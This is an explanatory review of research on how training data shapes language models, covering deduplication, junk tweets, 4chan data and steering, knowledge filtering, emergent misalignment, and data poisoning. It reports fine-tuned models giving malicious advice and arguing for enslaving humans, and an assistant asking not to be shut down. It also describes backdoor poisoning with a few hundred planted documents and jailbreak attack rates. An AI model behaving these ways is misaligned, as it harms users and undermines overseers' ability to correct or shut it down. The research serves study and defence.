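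Developers usually remove near-duplicate pages with a method called MinHash, which breaks each page into overlapping runs of a few words and computes short codes from them, so that similar pages tend to share codes. They then keep one page from each group of similar pages. This misses passages that recur inside otherwise different pages, such as menus and copyright notices. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that a looser similarity threshold would catch more of these passages but would also delete pages with plenty of original text.

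Which pages count as duplicates may depend on the model. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that two pages with the same content in different words push a more capable model's parameters in the same direction, so the second page adds little. Larger models also train on larger collections, where such pairs are more common.

The benefit of removing copies also varies. *FineWeb2* (2025) compares models trained on multilingual web text before and after copies were removed. Removing them improved the models in most languages but hardly helped in some, and the amount of text available in a language did not explain the difference. Even in those languages, models improved when the developers repeated some pages in the training data, using the original number of copies of each page as a guide. The number of copies therefore seems to give some indication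 of which pages are useful for training.

The case for unfiltered text has a serious gap because the unfiltered text that did better in the Stanford experiments was nearly free of copies, while most documents in the full archive are copies. A random sample of 670 million tokens contains about one page in 360,000 from the full pool, so a page and its only copy will almost never both be in it. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that the sample differs from the archive in this way and do not expect it to change their conclusions, but they have no experiment that shows this.

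### Further training on popular tweets

In all these experiments, the training data mixed junk with better text from the start. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, instead gave junk to models that were already trained. They took four models that could follow instructions, trained them further on posts from Twitter (now X), and then briefly trained each on instruction examples again. "Brain rot" is slang for the effect of trivial online content on people.

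The study used two definitions of junk. Under the first, junk posts were short (under 30 tokens) and popular (more than 500 likes, reposts and replies), while the comparison posts were long (over 100 tokens) and had no likes, reposts or replies. Under the second, a language model sorted the posts into sensational and well-written ones, and its labels matched those of human raters 76 percent of the time. The first kind of junk amounted to about 1.2 million tokens, or roughly ten novels.

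One of the models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, was trained on several mixtures of junk and comparison posts. The scores below show the percentage of difficult school science questions it answered correctly when reasoning step by step, and its score on a test of finding information in long texts.

| Share of junk | Science, short popular junk | Long texts, short popular junk | Science, sensational junk |
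|---|---|---|---|
| No further training on posts | 77.2 | 93.9 | 77.2 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 |

The junk lowered scores, but not in proportion to its amount. The first half of the short popular junk lowered the science score by about 3 points, and the second half lowered it by 12. Sensational posts did no visible harm until they made up all of the data. Even the comparison posts lowered the science score by 5 points in the first experiment, so some of the loss came from further training on tweets of any kind.

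Xing and colleagues examined the wrong answers with the help of another model and found that the most common fault was skipped reasoning. After junk training, 84 percent of the failures contained no reasoning. A model trained on posts of under 30 tokens could well learn to answer briefly, which would look like a loss of ability on any question that needs several steps.

In a separate test, the researchers chose posts by popularity alone, and the science score was 16.6 points lower with popular posts than with unpopular ones. When they chose posts by length alone, the gap was 10 points. They think the popularity result goes beyond "garbage in, garbage out" because popularity does not measure quality. It isn't clear what popular posts have in common that would lower the score, and the researchers call the work a pilot study of one platform.

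The tweets may have done more harm than the gibberish because they came after the model had finished its original training. A model that trains on junk and good text together must keep predicting the good text well. Further training on tweets alone removes that requirement, so what the model learns from them can displace what it learned before. The results in the table fit this explanation, since a mixture with 20 percent junk did almost no harm.

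Further training repaired only part of the damage. Ordinary web text helped a little, and more instruction examples helped more. Before the repair, the models were 20 points below the original on the science questions and 23 points below it on long texts. After training on instruction examples with nearly five times as many tokens as the junk, the best repaired models were still 17 and 9 points below it.

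## Adding 4chan posts to a language model's training data

Mixing offensive text into pretraining data may make a model easier to correct, unlike the popular tweets in the "brain rot" experiments. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* using posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive discussions.

Developers usually remove such text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filtering sexual content and personal data out of the pretraining text. The research below mostly concerns "toxic" text, meaning text scored as likely to be obscene, insulting or threatening by Perspective API, a public classifier trained on forum comments.

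### What a toxicity filter costs

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of these filters in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections of public text. Some selections left out every page above a certain Perspective score, and one left out the least toxic pages instead. The table shows results for C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, as percentage changes from the model trained on all of C4.

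| Pages removed | Text left | Toxic output | Recognising toxic text | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

The strictest filter halved toxic output, but the model also became worse at recognising toxic text, even after fine-tuning on that task. Websites need models that can recognise abuse to help moderate it. Having less training text probably does not explain the loss, because a general quality filter that removed more than half of C4 improved recognition.

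Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, so the smallest differences may be chance. They concluded that developers should give priority to recognition during pretraining, since other methods can reduce toxic output later. They did not test whether those methods work better on a model that has read more toxic text.

### Mixing C4 with 4chan

Li and colleagues trained Olmo-1B, an open model design with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus enough 4chan posts to make up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 percent of the data. They trained two models for each mixture. The 4chan posts did not replace any clean text, just as the random labels did not replace correct ones in the experiments of Rolnick and colleagues.

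Adding the posts hardly affected the models' general knowledge. Accuracy on the MMLU exam questions was 31.2 percent without 4chan, 32.8 percent when 4chan made up 20 percent of the training data, and 31.4 percent when it made up 25 percent. Guessing gets 25 percent, so these scores are weak and the small rise means little. The average over eight other tests stayed between 51 and 52 percent. The models got steadily better at recognizing toxic text as the share of 4chan rose.

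The models also wrote more toxic text. Li and colleagues had each model continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, many of which disparage minorities, and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, sentence openings that tend to draw out offensive text. Perspective API scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. With 10 percent 4chan data in training, the score rose from 41 to 50 on the first set and from 31 to 46 on the second. So far, the results fit "garbage in, garbage out".

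### Concepts that share a direction

The reason to expect an advantage is the way a model stores concepts. At each step, a language model represents the text it has read as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Concepts often correspond to directions in that space, so the further a point lies in the "toxic" direction, the more toxic the text. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap instead of being at right angles to each other.

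Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept. The overlap is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the two concepts' directions, so it is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they lie on the same line.

Suppose a model represents three features, toxicity, politics and cooking, in only two dimensions. If their directions are spread evenly, 120 degrees apart, every overlap is 0.5. The model could instead have politics and cooking 20 degrees apart and toxicity nearly at right angles to both (80 degrees from one and 100 from the other). Toxicity then has an entanglement of 0.17, while politics and cooking each have 0.94.

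The arrangement of these directions matters when someone tries to suppress toxicity by pushing the model's internal state away from it. A push of 10 units also moves the state 5 units along the politics direction in the even arrangement, but only 1.7 units when toxicity has a nearly separate direction. If toxicity's direction were close to that of politics, the same push would move the state 9.4 units along politics, and the model would lose much of its ability to write about elections.

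Li and colleagues tested whether the amount of data affects the overlap by training tiny models with four internal dimensions on sequences of four symbols, generated by three rules. Each combination of a rule and a symbol counted as a concept, so there were 12 concepts in four dimensions. At least one pair must therefore overlap by 0.43 or more, however the model arranges them. They varied how many sequences came from one of the rules and trained ten models for each amount.

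When that rule was rare, its concepts were more entangled than the others. As its share grew, their entanglement fell sharply towards the other concepts' average of about 0.8. By analogy, a model trained only on clean text might store toxicity in a direction that it mostly uses for something else. The experiment shows only that extra examples bring a rare concept's entanglement closer to that of common ones, not that they give the concept its own direction.

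In the Olmo models, the researchers looked for the toxicity direction with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers. They trained one probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads, the parts that carry information from earlier words to the current one, using 8,960 texts that people had rated for toxicity. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25 percent 4chan than in the model without it. The 4chan model also had more heads with very accurate probes, which matters more for suppression. Entanglement in the larger models remains an inference, because probes measure how well a model separates toxic text from other text, not how much the toxicity direction overlaps with other concepts.

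### Steering the model as it writes

The main correction was inference-time intervention, a form of steering that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A program picks the 30 attention heads that best distinguish toxic from harmless text. Each time the model produces a token, the program adds a fixed set of numbers to the outputs of those heads to shift them in the harmless direction. Li and colleagues set the size of this shift, called the steering strength, to 4 (weak), 8 (medium) or 12 (strong).

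The table compares models trained on clean text with models whose training data was 10 percent 4chan posts. The loss on ordinary web text measures how much the correction reduced general ability.

| Correction | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
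| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

With every correction in the table, the model trained with 4chan posts was less toxic than the clean model. Even with weak steering, its ToxiGen score was lower than the clean model's under strong steering, and its loss barely increased. Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan posts made up ten percent of the training data. It rose again at higher percentages but stayed below that of the steered clean model. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best percentage for their own models by experiment.

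The 4chan model's advantage is less clear when the models are compared at similar loss. Under medium steering, the 4chan model had a loss of 2.85 and scored 14.3 on RealToxicityPrompts. Under strong steering, the clean model had a loss of 2.88 and scored slightly better, at 13.3. In the same comparison on ToxiGen, the 4chan model did much better (8.2 against 19.8). RealToxicityPrompts may be the fairer test, because the researchers chose the 10 percent mix for its ToxiGen results and also trained their probes on ToxiGen texts.

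Medium and strong steering also raised the loss about twice as much in the 4chan model as in the clean one. Under strong steering, the probability that the 4chan model typically gave to the correct next token fell by almost half. If its toxicity direction had little overlap with other features, steering should have raised the loss less. The same setting may steer the 4chan model more strongly, but these results don't show that its toxicity was less entangled with other features.

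Other corrections gave mixed results. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, brought the clean model to 38.9 on ToxiGen and the 10 percent model to 27.5. The benefit again shrank when the share of 4chan reached 20 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning on instructions left the clean and 10 percent models close, at 39.3 and 37.6.

Li and colleagues also ran an automated attack that searches for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46 percent of 200 requests with the clean model and 38.5 percent with the 4chan model. The difference of 15 requests is small enough that it could be due to chance.

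### Limits of the result

The benefit depends on steering. Without it, the model trained on 10 percent 4chan data is more toxic. A company that runs its own model can keep steering on, but anyone who downloads a published model can leave it out.

The models were also small and trained on at most 25.7 billion tokens, about a twentieth of what some teams use for research models. All the toxic text came from one forum with a recognisable style, so a model may easily form a concept of "sounds like 4chan". Steering the model away from that concept might do less to reduce politely worded prejudice, which Perspective API might also miss.

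A second study, *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), found partial support with models of 1.7 billion parameters. It rated web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained one model only on pages rated 0. After safety training, all the models refused nearly all harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school maths problems, which often weakens the effects of safety training. Afterwards, the model trained on all the pages complied with 38.8 percent of harmful requests, compared with 43.8 percent for the model trained only on pages rated 0.

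But Maini and colleagues got much better results by rewriting the harmful pages than by leaving them unchanged. Adding versions that explained the harm brought compliance with harmful requests down to 33.6 percent. Adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1 percent, and adding educational texts about why the requests were wrong lowered it to 20.0 percent. A model may therefore need to learn about harmful text, but not from the original posts.

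Results from image generators suggest the opposite. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator on datasets with different shares of violent, sexual or otherwise unsafe images. They tested each version on 10,000 prompts, 90% of which were written to elicit such images.

| Unsafe images in training | Unsafe images produced |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
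| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

More unsafe training images always led to more unsafe output, though the increase was far less than proportional. The uncorrected language models also got worse with more toxic text. On harmless prompts, though, every version of the image generator produced about 1 percent unsafe images. The closest thing to a correction was replacing the part that reads the prompt with one trained to ignore unsafe meanings. With this replacement, the generator trained on filtered images still produced less unsafe output than the one trained on 1.2 percent unsafe images, at 9.6 against 13.0 percent. Friedrich and colleagues did not try steering, so their results don't rule out a benefit like the one in the 4chan experiment.

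### Removing knowledge instead of behaviour

Filtering has worked much better against dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build a model that would know little about biological weapons even after someone had tampered with it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For one version, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to the subject, which was about 8 percent of the documents. The filtered model did much worse on questions about the subject and about as well on unrelated tests.

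The model was also slow to relearn the subject. When the researchers trained it on 305 million tokens of the missing kind of text, it resisted regaining the knowledge more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. It could still use the information when someone put a relevant passage in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also added false documents about the subject, expecting these to confuse the model further. The false text often raised its test scores instead, possibly because it taught the model enough vocabulary to guess well.

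*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and compared dropping whole documents with hiding only the medical words and phrases inside them. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with those words and phrases hidden predicted medical articles only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Dropping whole documents was equivalent to using about 1/30 of the computing. Both effects grew with model size, which suggests that filtering would still work in larger models.

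The result that seems to contradict Li and colleagues most directly came from training these models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model trained without the medical passages refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused ordinary ones. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on what the filter removes. Technical know-how requires precise facts that appear in only a few documents, so a model trained without those documents has no other source for them. Insulting someone takes no rare facts. A model trained only on polite pages still learns the words and can combine them into an insult, so filtering out examples of insults doesn't remove the ability.

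Rathi and Radford argue that a model can refuse medical questions by noticing unfamiliar words. It can't spot an insult that way, because its words also occur in harmless text. Their tests fit this explanation. Models trained on filtered data could tell medical text from other text almost as well as models trained on unfiltered data, but they were worse at telling neurology papers from infectious disease papers. Longpre and colleagues saw the same kind of loss when they filtered toxic text.

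There is some evidence of the same divide in image generators. Nudity and sexual content in their output rose closely with the share of unsafe training images, but hateful images and depictions of self-harm had no clear link to it. A generator needs training images of naked bodies to draw them, but it can probably produce a humiliating scene after training only on ordinary pictures.

Nobody has yet removed both kinds of text from the same model's training data and compared the results, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. If it is right, a developer could keep some abusive text to help with later correction and filter out weapons research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers filtering effective against some unwanted abilities, but warns that it is expensive at the scale of modern training data, makes mistakes and can lower the quality of the remaining data.

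## Small amounts of wrong advice in training data

The models trained on 4chan posts wrote more text like 4chan posts, as expected, but training can also change a model in ways that don't resemble the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models at the time, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming and argued for enslaving humans.

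A model is misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with what its developers intended. Betley and colleagues called this case "emergent" because narrow examples led to a broad change in the model's behaviour. Training on a control dataset, in which users asked for insecure code for an innocent reason such as a security class, did not have this effect. "Garbage in, garbage out" predicts that the model will write bad code, but not that it will give bad answers to questions the training data did not cover.

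### Wrong answers in eight subjects

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI then tested whether code was a special case. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones had more technical detail. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers.

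The researchers scored the copies on 44 prompts, including one that asked what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second model marked an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Merely wishing for more power did not count. If an answer was incoherent, the researchers had the copy answer again.

Training GPT-4o on any of the sets of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on wrong car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

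Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The scoring probably explains part of this difference. The grader treated satirical or absurd answers as incoherent, and the copies trained on obviously wrong advice gave more answers of that kind, so some of their bad answers weren't counted.

Developers rarely fine-tune a model only on errors, so Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and wrong answers in datasets of 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health answers (1,500 examples) were subtly wrong, but in the code dataset it appeared only when 75 percent of the examples (4,500) were insecure. These amounts are tiny compared with a pretraining set, but they are not small shares of the fine-tuning data.

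Repairing the model took far less data than misaligning it. Wang and colleagues took the copy trained on 6,000 insecure answers and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned, and about 200 examples removed the problem. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 percent after 35 steps, but the copy repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. On a wider set of tests, the rates of some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

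### The persona explanation

Wang and colleagues propose that the effect starts in pretraining, when a language model reads the words of many kinds of people, including con artists and villains, and learns to continue text in each one's style. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice can reduce the loss by making the model write more like a character who would give such advice. That character would also give different answers to questions about ruling the world or making money quickly, so the change spreads to topics outside the fine-tuning data.

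A rough calculation shows how this could depend on the share of bad examples. Suppose a careful adviser gives dangerous advice in 1 percent of answers and a malicious one in 90 percent. Each dangerous answer multiplies the odds that the adviser is malicious rather than careful by 90, and each sound answer divides them by about ten. If half the examples are dangerous, the odds grow about ninefold with every two examples. If a quarter are, the odds fall by a factor of about 11 with every four examples. The odds stay level when about a third of the examples are dangerous.

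Fine-tuning does not do this calculation, and the 1 and 90 percent are invented. But it does shift the model towards whatever makes the examples more probable. Ordinary programmers often write insecure code, so it is weaker evidence of malice than dangerous medical advice. This may be why a larger share of insecure code was needed.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Their dictionary had 2.1 million directions, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. Researchers call these directions features, a different use of the word from the columns of a table.

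They compared the average strength of each feature before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers, took the 1,000 that had grown the most, and pushed the original GPT-4o along each one. One of the ten features with the strongest effect, the "toxic persona" feature, responds most to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts that ask a chatbot to play someone without rules. Pushing the original model along this feature made it answer like a comically evil character, and pushing the misaligned copies the other way suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm.

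The toxic persona feature had already grown when only 5 percent of the examples were bad, even though the model still scored zero for misalignment. A developer could therefore use the feature as an early warning, at least for a problem that somebody has already identified.

### Rival explanations and later tests

*Re-Emergent Misalignment (2025)* offers the simpler explanation that narrow fine-tuning wears away the alignment that developers had trained into the model. Wang and colleagues found evidence that this isn't the full explanation. They repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, and training on wrong answers made it about as misaligned as the normal version. They also got the effect in a reasoning model by rewarding wrong answers, without showing it examples of them. A reward is a single number that carries little information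 about how a malicious character talks, so the model must have had most of that information already.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment (2026)* raises another possibility, that the fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. It proposes testing this by preserving that ability during harmful fine-tuning and checking whether the assistant still turns malicious.

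The persona account has held up fairly well in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal and security answers. The models then gave misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions 17 to 35 percent of the time. After training on good answers from the same fields, they did so at most once in 240 answers.

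Pushing the original version of the largest model along a single persona feature made 62 percent of its answers misaligned, compared with 35 percent after fine-tuning. In the three smaller models, pushing along features picked at random from those that had shifted most had almost no effect. A single "evil character" is too simple an explanation, though, because only a fifth of the features that looked relevant could cause misalignment, and some that caused it strongly did not reverse it when the researchers pushed the other way.

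Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question whether misalignment can be repaired so quickly. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. They also found that a sudden turn in the model's parameters, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, appeared only in the first round of training.

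*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) replies that Rao and colleagues generated the long safe answers themselves, so the flaw is not in the earlier studies' datasets. On this reading, matching the lengths removes the apparent immunity, and the original misalignment remains. That seems right, but the objection is still a reason for caution about the 200 examples in OpenAI's experiment, where some of the recovery may have come from a change in the style of the answers.

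### Errors that people wrote

Nearly all the bad examples in this research came from language models told to be wrong. Honest human mistakes seem to have a different effect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on real insecure functions from public software and on wrong maths solutions written by people. The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers only when they were also becoming incoherent. When the researchers stopped training while incoherence was still low, less than 1 percent of answers were misaligned. The toxic persona feature's activation hardly changed, and flawed human data did only slightly and inconsistently more damage than sound human data.

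In a more direct test, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the persona features, and found stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. They then fine-tuned three of the models on the best matches, after adding a prompt to each document and removing the web formatting. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6 percent, in a model that was incoherent 32 percent of the time.

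When GPT-4o mini instead used the same documents as inspiration for new questions and answers, misalignment in the largest model reached 10.4 percent and the model stayed coherent. Questions and answers inspired by random documents gave 4.0 percent. So the subject matter had an effect, but only in a question-and-answer form written by a model. The experiment cannot separate the form from the model's phrasing. (Models can also pass on traits through data that looks harmless, which is a separate effect.)

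A company that fine-tunes a model on its own support tickets, with the usual human errors, may therefore face less risk than these experiments suggest, though the risk may be greater than they suggest if the company has a model write the examples and gives it the wrong instructions.

### When the number matters more than the share

In the mixing experiment, the dataset always had 6,000 examples, so the number of bad ones and their share rose together. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the two separately in pretraining. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents scattered at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. With three runs of each combination, they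 trained 72 models.

The planted documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise, which is easy to measure. This worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 planted documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
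| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the effect of the planted examples. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. In fine-tuning experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters, the number of planted examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. In another test, however, a planted behaviour faded slowly when training continued on clean text alone. All the pretrained models are much smaller than today's leading ones, so applying the constant number of planted examples to those is an extrapolation.

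This looks inconsistent with the health answers, where a quarter of the dataset had to be bad. The difference is probably that correct health answers offset wrong ones, because both respond to the same sort of question, much as true labels offset random ones on photographs. Ordinary web pages never contain the planted phrase, so even another 200 billion tokens of them would give the model no example of what else could follow it. If this is right, the percentage of bad documents a filter removes is a poor guide to how the model will respond to rare inputs. A filter that removes 99.9 percent of them could still leave enough to teach the model the planted response.

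### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

A developer who discovers that a model has turned malicious would like to know which examples are responsible. The direct method is to remove one example, train the model again and see what changes, but this takes one training run per example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from statistics that estimates the result without retraining. The influence of a training example *z* on some measurable behaviour *f* is

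influence = −(∇*f*)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(*z*).

The last term, ∇L(*z*), is the gradient of the example's loss, a list of how fast that loss would rise if each parameter rose slightly, which shows which way the example pushes the model. The first term is the same kind of list for the behaviour, and the raised T means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters change. Where the loss curves steeply, the rest of the data holds the parameters in place, so dividing by H (H⁻¹) shrinks the estimate. Removing one of *n* examples changes the behaviour by about −1/*n* times its influence.

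Suppose a model has a single parameter, the number of minutes it says to boil an egg. Nine training examples give 8 minutes and one gives 18. If the loss is the squared error, training settles on the average, 9. At 9, the bad example's loss has a slope of 2 × (9 − 18) = −18, and each good example's loss has a slope of 2 × (9 − 8) = 2. The curvature H is 2. The behaviour *f* is the answer itself, so ∇*f* is 1.

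| Example removed | Influence | Estimated answer without it | Answer after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that gives 18 minutes | −1 × ½ × (−18) = 9 | 9 − 9/10 = 8.1 | 8.0 |
| One that gives 8 minutes | −1 × ½ × 2 = −1 | 9 + 1/10 = 9.1 | 9.11 |

The estimate identifies the bad example and is nearly correct about the size of its effect. It is slightly off because the formula assumes a tiny change in the example's weight, and removing a tenth of the data is a larger change than that.

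Koh and Liang showed that tracing a prediction back to the training data can expose a fault that is hard to see in the model itself. They trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. The data had 24 children under ten, three of whom were readmitted. They deleted 20 who were not, leaving three readmissions among four children, and the model then wrongly predicted readmission for many other children. The model's weight for "child" did not stand out, since 14 of its 127 inputs had larger weights. But when Koh and Liang traced one of the wrong predictions, they found that the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

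### What tracing costs in a large model

H is a single number for a model with one parameter, but for a model with seven billion parameters it is a table with 49 quintillion entries, which nobody can store or invert. Koh and Liang avoided building the table by approximating the product of H⁻¹ and ∇*f* directly, once for each behaviour. The program then needs only the gradient of each training example, but computing those gradients still means going through the whole dataset.

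Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. To make the computation feasible, they treated the network's layers as independent and replaced each layer's part of the large table the method requires with two much smaller tables. They also processed dozens of questions in each pass through the data. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the pretraining text.

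"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" examines why an AI assistant asked not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages only shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, they included a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Influence was generally spread over many passages, so there may be no single passage responsible.

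The method's assumptions also fail for large networks. The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, but developers stop long before that. Grosse and colleagues say their estimates describe a small adjustment to the finished model, not the effect of retraining without the example. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence functions did poorly on most of the tasks they tested. They attribute this to approximation errors, uncertain convergence and the fact that a change in parameters need not change behaviour. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), two versions of the method did badly on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and one sometimes gave a different result when repeated with the same settings.

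In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested the method on cases where they knew which sentences had taught the model something. They removed every training sentence that showed a certain grammatical pattern or stated a certain fact, retrained, and kept the cases in which the model no longer knew the pattern or fact. They then measured what share of the ten sentences ranked most influential came from the removed set. The share was up to 86 percent for the easiest grammatical pattern, but at most 35 percent for facts and at most 30 percent for pronouns such as "himself", for which a plain keyword search got 100 percent. Many of the other sentences were related, such as ones that mentioned Paris without France. The largest of these models had trained on only 5.6 billion tokens, and the method searched a sample of about five million sentences.

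Tracing works better on fine-tuning data, which is smaller. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on datasets of half sound and half bad examples, in areas including medical advice and code. In the formula, they replaced the single answer with a direction inside the model that stands for a trait, such as "evil". This helps because a malicious reply about revenge may also mention privacy law, and the ordinary formula then returns examples about law. When they removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained, the trait score fell substantially. Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent could make a model more "evil" than training on the whole mixture. With insecure code, training on the mixture gave a score of about 1 out of 100, and training on the selected examples gave a score about ten times as high.

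Scoring 1,000 examples took about 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to approximate H. At that speed, scoring a billion web pages would take 37 years on the same hardware. A faster method, which took 57 seconds, skips the gradients and measures how strongly each example activates the trait's direction. It failed on some datasets, such as school maths with deliberate mistakes, where nothing in the text looks evil.

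But the method that needs little computation did best on a real dataset of conversations written by people, 2 to 3 percent of them toxic. Fine-tuning on the whole dataset raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the safest 5 percent of the examples gave the same instruction score and an "evil" score of 0.8.

Any such ranking is an estimate until someone retrains the model without the suspect examples, which still takes a lot of computing time. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence? (2026)*, a study of how language models learn grammar, checking the rankings by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

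## Training models on text written by other models

In most of those experiments, researchers told a language model to write the bad examples. Models also write a good deal of the ordinary text on the web, which developers collect to train new models, so one model's mistakes can become another's training examples. If a model gets the height of a dam wrong and ten websites publish its answer, the next model trains on ten pages that repeat the same error, and more pages from the same source won't correct it.

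### How much of the web models have written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages that Common Crawl collected between January 2019 and August 2026. It estimates that about 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

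The researchers used two programs to detect machine-written text and corrected for their estimated error rates. They estimated how often the programs raised false alarms by running them on pages from before 2022, when almost nobody published machine-written text, and used texts of known origin to estimate how much the programs missed.

| Pages, August 2026 | Share with machine-written or edited text |
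|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Sites with the most important links | 11.6% |
| Sites with the least important links | 27.5% |

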